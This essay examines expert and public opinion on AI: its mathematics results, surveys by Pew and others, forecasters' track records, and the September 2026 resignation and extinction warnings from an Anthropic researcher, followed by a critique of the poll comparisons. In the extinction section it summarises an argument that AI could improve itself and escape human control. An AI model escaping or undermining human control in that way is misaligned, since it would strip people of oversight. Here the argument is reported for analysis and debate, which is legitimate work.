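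The other side used the same figures. Emerald Book's *The 91% Failure Rate* (2026), whose title apparently comes from the unsolved share of the 4,000 problems, calls the model "a brute-force guessing machine, not a reasoning intellect". Leech and colleagues call the success rate "insanely impressive". A failure rate means little without a comparison, and human mathematicians had so far solved none of these problems.

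People often play down the results by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that refute a general statement, which a machine might find by trying enough possibilities. This claim can be tested with numbers. It had some basis in May, when the most famous AI result was a disproof.

| Results | Share that were counterexamples or disproofs |
|---|---|
| October release, by a rough keyword search (机器之心) | about 50 of 372, or 13% |
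| October release (Leech and colleagues) | 78 of 372, or 21% |
| AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems (djbinder) | about 20% |
| Human results of the past decade on those problems (djbinder) | about 25% |

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI had helped to resolve 32 of the top 100 within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and counterexamples were slightly *less* common among the AI results than among the human ones. The counts overlap, since the October release contributes to all the AI figures, so they are not independent confirmations. They also leave out the problems on which AI failed. If AI solved most of the false conjectures it tried and few of the true ones, it would have a special talent for counterexamples that these shares could hide, and nobody can measure that until someone settles the rest. But the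 belief was about what AI mostly finds, and about four-fifths of what it has found is something else.

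## AI experts and the public asked the same questions

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked AI experts and the general public whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17 percent of the public. Nobody can yet check which group is right. Each group can explain the other's answer, the experts by saying that the public does not understand the technology and the public by saying that the experts make their living from it.

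### Pew's two surveys

Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. It emailed those it could trace, and 1,013 people who lived in the United States and worked on AI replied. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as research, so "expert" here includes more than machine learning specialists. Because nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match the profession, and they represent only the people who replied. For the public, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the population.

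| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US | 56% | 17% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
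| Are highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The two groups disagreed much more about AI's benefits than about its faults. The experts' answer on regulation deserves extra weight because stricter rules could leave many of them with less money or freedom. The public was not always the more pessimistic group, since 62 percent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

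Experts and the public may both be right about how much AI will benefit them personally, though their answers differ. Someone whose skills are in demand because of AI can reasonably expect to gain from it, and an illustrator to lose.

The overall expert figure of 56 percent depends partly on the mix of men and women who replied. Among the experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected a positive effect on the country, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, still more than 30 points above the public's. Female experts were three times as likely to be optimistic as women in the general public.

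A similar question in 2026 produced a much smaller gap. A public group answered it alongside the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers who make regular forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 57.5 percent of the experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years. The public members are mostly people who had been unusually engaged in earlier research, so they probably differed from Pew's respondents to begin with, and the smaller gap is weak evidence that the public has become more optimistic. About two-thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

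Researchers can expect AI to benefit the country and still think that companies are building it too quickly. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

### Could an AI system have experiences?

AI researchers and the public gave almost the same forecasts of when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults in May 2024.

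The median researcher put the chance that such a system already existed at 1 percent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 percent. For 2034, the researchers' median was 25 percent and the public's was 30 percent. For 2100, the medians were 70 and 60 percent, respectively. When answers to differently worded questions were combined, there was no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts. The public gave a higher chance that such a system would never exist, with a median of 25 percent compared with the researchers' 10 percent.

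The two groups differed far more on policy than on timelines. Forty-one percent of the public and 17 percent of the AI researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with experiences. Two-thirds of the public wanted the government to regulate these systems immediately, while AI researchers split almost evenly. Their timelines were too similar to explain this gap. Different estimates of danger may explain some of it, because 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of AI researchers thought that AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. The rest may come from differences in values or in how much each group minds rules on AI research.

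Dreksler and colleagues also asked AI researchers and the public to guess each group's forecasts for conscious machines. Both tended to guess dates that were too early, so each group tended to think the other expected conscious machines sooner than it did. Each guessed its own group's timeline accurately, however, when the question fixed a probability and asked for a year. Researchers who dismiss public worries as the product of wild expectations may be overestimating how soon the public expects these machines.

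### Why a gap does not show who is biased

Pew had found an even wider gap on genetically modified food. In January 2015, it reported that 88 percent of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered such food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. Two-thirds of the public also thought that scientists did not clearly understand its health effects, and so had little reason to defer to them.

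Finding out who was right required evidence about the food, since the size of the gap could not show it. In 2016 the US National Academies published a review of hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. On that question, the scientists were right and most of the public was too worried.

Pew's food question was about products that people had been eating for years, while its AI question was about the next two decades and what counts as a good effect. Knowing how a language model works helps only a little with predicting what employers, governments and criminals will do with it. The disagreement over AI is therefore weaker evidence than the disagreement over food that experts know better and the public needs reassurance.

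Experts may also be optimistic because optimists are more likely to become experts. Suppose that 17 percent of 10,000 people, or 1,700, think AI will be good for the country, and that 6 percent of these optimists go to work in AI, compared with 1 percent of the other 8,300. The field then has 102 optimists and 83 others, which makes it 55 percent optimists, almost exactly Pew's figure, even though nobody changed their mind. Nobody has measured how strong this selection is, and most of Pew's experts chose their careers before ChatGPT. Selection would have to be strong to explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain part of it. Braman and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that people who already knew about nanotechnology were also relaxed about nuclear power and guns.

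Money could have a similar effect. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts who worked for companies. This difference could arise because company staff have a reason to think well of their employers, because they see safeguards that outsiders don't, or because people who distrust companies may avoid working for them.

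### Checking forecasts against results

A better test is to compare experts' predictions with what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that these predictions are less reliable than they look. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. In the same survey, the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year difference has no good justification, and a single expert date needs a wide margin of error.

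Short-term predictions are easier to score. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists in various fields and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the results for the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the AI specialists had given the actual outcomes a 24.6 percent probability, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

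The specialists were too pessimistic about AI, but less so than the superforecasters, who were skilled forecasters from outside the field. Specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They also overestimated by more how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that specialists are better forecasters in general. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

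Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They made these predictions for the end of 2025:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
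| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue the companies reached. They also overestimated how worried the public would be, which is understandable for people who think about AI danger every day.

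Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, extends the record to October 2026. He argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that AI is moving quickly, but he also grades his own forecasts and finds several much too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, more than most of the expert panel expected. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

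Well-known individuals have also made predictions that failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The five forecasts were chosen for their prominence, so they are not a fair sample. Still, Hinton is among the most respected specialists in machine learning, and he was wrong about radiology, which he had never practiced.

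Judgments of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development, can depend on when they are made. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. By November, the same group had calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. That calculation relies on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was making progress at twice its historical rate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times.

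In large surveys, AI specialists have therefore erred mostly by underestimating AI. Their largest underestimates were of its performance on tests with checkable answers, especially in mathematics, and of its revenue. The clearest overestimates were about how soon AI would replace people in whole occupations, and came from a few famous individuals whose predictions attracted attention because they were bold. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

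Whether the underestimates amount to bias depends on what the forecasters could have known. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that simply continued existing trends beat the typical individual forecaster, which is the sort of evidence Hahn and Harris ask for. But that result covers all 38 questions, many of them about things that barely change from year to year, so it is weaker evidence about AI in particular. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he chose a forecast in between, which was reasonable even though it proved wrong.

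### The week before the Riemann proof

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less pessimistic in late summer 2025. *Wave 2* (2025) records the panel's median forecast as a 10 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

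The experts took care with their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Some of their low numbers reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Someone who read the question strictly could have expected a proof in 2026 and still answered close to zero for 2027. Others doubted the technology itself. One wrote that AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". A more hopeful group cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The doubters mostly ignored this statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

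Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, days before Alpöge announced his proof, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in 2035. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and that many forecasters do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Forecasters had been revising their estimates after the year's other mathematical results, but far too slowly.

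A median forecast of 2035 does not rule out a proof in 2026. If a forecaster spread the 50 percent chance of an earlier proof evenly over nine years, each year would get about 5.6 percent. Events that unlikely happen often, so one early proof would be weak evidence of bias. But the Olympiad medal, the FrontierMath results and the solutions to other open problems also came earlier than forecasters expected. The same improvement in AI's mathematical ability contributed to all of these results, so the errors are closer to one very large mistake that forecasters kept making for four years than to several independent ones.

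The proof may then have raised some people's expectations too far. Within a week, one betting market's odds that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. P versus NP asks whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

The experts have earned some trust about what AI will soon be able to do, but that doesn't settle Pew's question about whether it will make the country better off over the next 20 years. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

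### The certainty trough

Surveys usually group experts together, but the people who make a technology may see it differently from those who manage it, sell it or rely on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Engineers who worked on the systems doubted the official accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. People who supported the missile programme but didn't produce the figures tended to accept them. Those who distrusted the whole enterprise or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, also had strong doubts. Doubt was therefore lowest among people at a middle distance from the work, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

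An engineer may see the failed tests and awkward adjustments, while a manager sees only a number in a report. MacKenzie drew his curve as a rough scheme, though, and did not measure it. Makers can also become too attached to their work. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied climate modellers, argued in 2005 that some of them were poor judges of their own models' weaknesses, and that scientists who worked with observations could see those weaknesses better.

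The AI data are only weak evidence for or against MacKenzie's curve. Dreksler and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their forecasts about subjective experience, and the medians were 51 percent for AI researchers and 52 percent for the public. Those figures are nearly equal, but they cover only two groups, and building a language model may give nobody special insight into whether it feels anything. In Pew's survey, a third of the public was unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally, while at most 9 percent of experts gave no clear answer. This matches the rise in uncertainty at the far end of MacKenzie's curve, but people are often unsure about a subject simply because they know little about it. Pew's company experts trusted companies more than its university experts did, but the company group mixes people who train models with people who sell them, and MacKenzie's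 idea separates those two groups.

Distance from the research seems to explain part of the Erdős episode, in which an OpenAI vice president exaggerated what a mathematician had described accurately. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the company's researchers also had to backtrack.

A proper test would need at least three groups: people who train the most advanced models, people who sell them or build products on them, and outsiders. Each person would give a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain some future result, such as next year's revenue or a test score. If MacKenzie is right about AI, the second group would give the narrowest ranges. Its certainty would be a bias only if the results fell outside those ranges much more than a tenth of the time. Otherwise, the narrow ranges would reflect knowledge.

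## The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. MacKenzie would expect people who do such technical work to have doubts. Coxon doubted that anyone would be able to control the technology, though he did not doubt that it worked.

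He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, also reports him saying that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. By the next morning, two other Anthropic researchers had publicly made the same claims.

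The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Within a day of Coxon's posts he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

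CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the story within days, and Fox News did so later. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, and Bill Ackman, an investor who supports Donald Trump, replied to Coxon's thread with the word "concerning". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, cited it as a reason to pass a bill on an AI "kill switch". The conservative podcaster Patrick Bet-David compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and doubted that any country would stop first. On 11 September, Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction, only about America failing to "win AI", and he soon called the fears a hoax.

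Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agreed with Coxon, his former employee. In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that companies should limit how fast their models gain new abilities, a much milder proposal than Coxon's accusations might suggest. SmarterArticles reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea at least in part.

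### Why this warning spread

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar complaints. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but mostly people who already followed the industry noticed. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 made headlines around the world, but he was already famous, while hardly anyone had heard of Coxon.

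Two days after the resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert offered an explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, conditions changed during 2026, when AI agents were involved in a security incident at the company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, and people outside the industry began to think that AI might concern them. He argued that Coxon then gave these people the simplest possible story, that AI might kill them.

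This explanation is plausible, but Lambert wrote it after Coxon had already attracted attention. If nobody had noticed Coxon, an equally sensible writer could have explained that people were tired of AI warnings. The repeated polls also cast some doubt on the idea that the public had become easier to frighten, since about as many Americans were worried about AI ending the human race in April 2026 as in April 2023. If the public had become more receptive to warnings, it was probably because people found powerful AI easier to believe in, not because more of them were afraid of it.

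Publicity may have mattered as much as mood. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert also guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plan and asked them to share the posts. He calls such requests normal practice and sees no conspiracy.

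Help from advocates would reduce what readers could infer from the number of people repeating the warning. If forty campaigners share a post because a friend asked them to, their agreement adds little evidence to the friend's own. Such help would not make Coxon insincere, because someone who thinks that everyone may die has good reason to seek publicity.

Hubinger's reply probably helped too. The company could dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled more easily than it could Hubinger, who still worked there. His figure of "more than 10 percent" also fit in a headline and was as easy to repeat as "95 percent" had been in the summer of 2025.

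Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blames the news media. He argues that stories about the end of the world let outlets attract readers without confronting the wealthy and powerful. That may be true, but outlets had the same incentive when Leike resigned, so that incentive doesn't explain why they seized on this resignation.

Luck may explain some of the difference. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs in separate online groups, where members could see what others in their own group had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups. Early attention attracted more attention, so a song's quality only partly predicted its success. Lambert writes that nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the posts would spread, as one would expect if chance played a large part.

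### What a resignation can show

Coxon's resignation from a well-paid job is evidence that he meant what he wrote, because people who don't believe their own warning have less reason to give up a salary for it. The economist Michael Spence described a similar effect in 1973. He showed that employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as unsuitable applicants would find the degree harder to obtain.

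How much it cost him is less clear. Bode points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and says he had already made "a small fortune", though this leaves out his time at OpenAI. He also gained a large audience. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 was a stronger signal. He refused to promise not to criticise the company and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.)

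Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing but has no doubt that Coxon was sincere. Lambert also reports that established researchers who knew Coxon vouched for his intentions. Americans were less sure about AI industry leaders. In a Politico poll the following week, about half thought that the leaders issuing warnings believed what they were saying.

Sincere people can still be wrong. In 2011 some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping left their jobs or spent their savings because they expected the Day of Judgement on 21 May. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, by contrast, was right when he risked his career in January 1986 by arguing against the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. His warning was good evidence because of the details he gave, not the risk he took. He could say which part might fail, a rubber seal, and why cold weather made failure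 more likely, and he could point to damaged seals from earlier flights.

A single resignation is also weak evidence because so many people could have resigned. Suppose 5,000 people work on advanced AI models. Suppose too that, even if the models pose no risk of extinction, one worker in a thousand would come to think they do and quit in public. The chance of at least one such resignation is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

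If the risk is real and one worker in a hundred would quit, the chance of at least one alarmed resignation is practically 1. Such a resignation is therefore almost certain in both cases, and hearing of one should barely change anyone's mind. The *number* of resignations would be far more informative, since about five people would quit in the first case and about fifty in the second.

The number of remaining employees who agree with those who leave matters more. Lambert believes a substantial group at the leading companies holds views like Coxon's, though he isn't sure it is a majority. An anonymous survey of their staff would be better evidence than any number of posts. Even if it showed wide agreement, that agreement might have a common cause. Lambert describes a "religious energy" at these companies, especially Anthropic, and thinks working there distorts people's understanding of technical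 progress.

Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. According to the summary printed with his article, most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong, and working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. The forecasting record does not support this as a general rule, since AI specialists underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public did. Lambert concedes that researchers at these companies have been "right again and again" about capabilities, more so than he was. But a good record on short-term forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction, as the 2022 tournament suggested.

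Two claims in Hubinger's post deserve different treatment. His estimate of more than 10 percent could make Anthropic's products look powerful, so a reader who distrusts the company has some reason to discount it. His admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence is harder to explain as advertising. He was also in a very good position to know whether the company had such a plan, while many outsiders could judge as well as he could what a superintelligence would do.

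### Where the 10 percent comes from

Much of the press criticism was about this number. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". He was writing for Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against the AI companies. He regards the danger of AI-built biological weapons as "very real", but thinks that vague predictions of doom, which he considers criti-hype, make people less willing to believe specific ones.

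Jones is right that nobody measured the 10 percent. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but humanity has no past extinctions to count. Hubinger's number is his judgment of how likely extinction is. A round number is reasonable here because 11.3 percent would suggest a precision that nobody has.

Lambert sets out the argument for this belief in order to dispute it. AI is already better than people at some kinds of work, and companies increasingly use it to build the next AI. According to the argument, AI will take over more of this work, improve itself faster and faster, surpass people in every important area and escape their control. The mathematical results and the tests of Mythos are strong evidence for the early steps. Jones's statement that there is no evidence for "recursive self-improvement" is therefore too sweeping if the term covers AI that speeds up AI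 research, but fair if it means a runaway process.

Lambert accepts that AI helps researchers but disputes that this will lead to a sudden explosion in AI abilities. People still have to decide how to build models and how to divide scarce computing power, which slows progress. A system can also be superhuman at mathematics and programming but have poor intuition or little creativity, and faster programming won't necessarily fix that. He calls this slower process "lossy self-improvement". His argument gives less reason to doubt that AI could become dangerous gradually.

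A reporter could have made the disagreement visible by asking for the steps. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will become superhuman in every important area within a decade, a 50 percent chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 40 percent chance that this would kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives 10 percent. A sceptic who puts each step at 20 percent arrives at 0.8 percent. The two researchers would sound as though they lived in different worlds, but a reader who saw their working could look for evidence on the step that divided them most. (The method can also mislead, because multiplying the steps of one story leaves out every other way in which a disaster could happen.)

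Human survival until September 2036 would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's 10 percent estimate, since he also considered survival the most likely outcome. Someone who now finds his estimate and a risk of zero equally believable should, after those ten years, still give his estimate a 47 percent chance of having been right. This makes extinction estimates nearly impossible to score. The steps that lead to them are easier to check, since researchers can measure each year how much AI speeds up their work.

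### Were journalists too credulous?

Bode wrote that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" and that outlets such as the *New York Times* nevertheless presented Coxon as a brave rebel. Some coverage did make Coxon's warning more frightening. The web address of an earlier Mediaite story says he warned that AI "will" kill us all "within a decade", whereas he had written "could" and "by the end of the decade". Bode was no more careful, and made the warning sound sillier by describing Coxon's main concern as software that had "gone sentient". The posts that Gilmour quotes are about hacking, self-improvement and power, and don't mention sentience.

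Bode also emphasized a Fox News interview in which Coxon said that Trump could make a good deal with China and agreed with him that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". Bode took this as a sign that Coxon was not a reliable narrator, and thought reporters should have asked how he voted. Poor judgement about the climate might be a small reason to trust someone less on other subjects. But Coxon's vote has no bearing on whether AI companies can control what they build, and a reader who needs to know it before judging the warning is relying on party affiliation.

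The philosopher Émile Torres more usefully asks that readers know what ideas the speakers bring with them. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced both the pursuit and the fear of superintelligence to a group of related movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Someone who thinks extinction would prevent trillions of future lives has a strong reason to talk about even a small chance of it. Such a person may also have entered the field because of that fear, just as optimists may be more likely to become AI experts. A sentence about Hubinger's job and outlook would help readers understand why he worries about extinction, but not whether he is right.

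The strongest defence of the coverage is that what senior staff believe is news whether or not they are right. If an airline's head of safety said there was a 10 percent chance of its whole fleet crashing, newspapers would report it without waiting for an engineer's calculation. Passengers would want to know that he believed it and that he still worked there. Legislators deciding whether to regulate Anthropic had a similar reason to want to know that the leader of a safety team thought the company had no adequate plan.

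But this defence only justifies reporting that Hubinger believes it. A story that moves from "a researcher thinks" to "AI may soon" needs other evidence, and some journalists looked for it. On 9 September the Guardian published an analysis of how seriously to take the warnings. It consulted the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a former British defence secretary, as well as sceptics such as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who considers such scenarios a distraction. *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), an episode of the public radio programme On the Media, covered what it called a "feverish debate".

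Coverage that quotes both camps can still leave people no better informed. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026) complains in its subheadline that coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Machine learning specialists don't have an answer about extinction for reporters to pass on, but reporters could have explained which parts of the argument have supporting evidence.

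Nobody quoted here counted articles, so the criticism shows that credulous stories existed but not how common they were. The columnists were also writing for readers who could enjoy their scorn. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, attributed the apocalyptic talk partly to the industry's desire for investment. That motive fits a chief executive better than a man who resigned and said publicly that his employer was behaving irresponsibly.

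By December the scorn had spread to other warnings. Jennifer O'Connell's column *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* (2026) has a summary complaining that the people who issue warnings never seem able to name companies that could be shut down, though Coxon had named two in his first post. The "doomsday klaxon" that prompted the column, according to its picture caption, was a call from technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes that a future quantum computer could not break. That call proposed a specific precaution against a specific danger, which critics had said was missing in September. One column is only an anecdote, but it illustrates what Jones feared.

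### Why 53 percent and 63 percent do not show a rise

In October 2025 a Yahoo News/YouGov poll asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's resignation, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults about the *risk* that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. SmarterArticles compared the two figures and concluded that "the belief rose on cue".

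The two polls' questions are too different for their results to be compared directly, because the same person could honestly fall in one majority and not the other without changing her mind. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance is slightly more than 10 percent would probably call that a moderate or even a significant risk, which would put her in Politico's 63 percent. But she would not be in Yahoo's 53 percent, because an event with a 10 percent chance is unlikely.

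The result also depends on which answers count as fear. Politico's 63 percent consists of 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Leaving out the moderate answers gives 37 percent, which would suggest that fear had fallen by 16 points since October 2025. A third poll, by the American magazine The Argument, found in May and June 2026 that about a quarter of 3,008 voters thought extinction by AI likely. Treating the three headline figures as one series would implausibly mean that fear halved in about seven months and then more than doubled by September.

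News reports dropped the wording almost immediately. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept the word "risk" and mentioned the recent warnings. In Express News' Urdu headline, *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), 63 percent of Americans believe that AI can end humanity, which a person could believe while considering the risk tiny.

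Answers to such questions are also somewhat unreliable. In the Yahoo poll, 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, while 61 percent, according to Android Central, thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have considered both likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44 percent considered AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion. Many people seem to use "somewhat likely" to mean that they can imagine something happening.

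### What the repeated questions show

The best way to measure a change in opinion is to ask the same question again. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility" that AI will wipe out humanity. These are the shares who were very or somewhat concerned:

| When YouGov asked | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
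| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The April 2023 figure, from YouGov (2023), is the most precise because 20,810 people answered. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 people that November. The low point appears in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and a later YouGov article gives the two figures for 2025. The latest poll, YouGov (2026), surveyed 1,099 people and has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The nine-point rise from late 2024 is probably real, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to interpret.

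In the poll question, "concerned about the possibility" can mean that a person thinks extinction is fairly likely, or only that it would be very bad. But this ambiguity should affect every poll about equally as long as the wording stays the same.

YouGov asked again in September. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it had gone from 45 to 44. If about three in ten adults are liberals and concern among everyone else stayed the same, this change would add nearly six points to the national figure. Concern therefore probably rose nationally, but very unevenly and by less than the Politico headline might suggest. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports growing worries, based on a separate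 poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September. YouGov's British branch found the same in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

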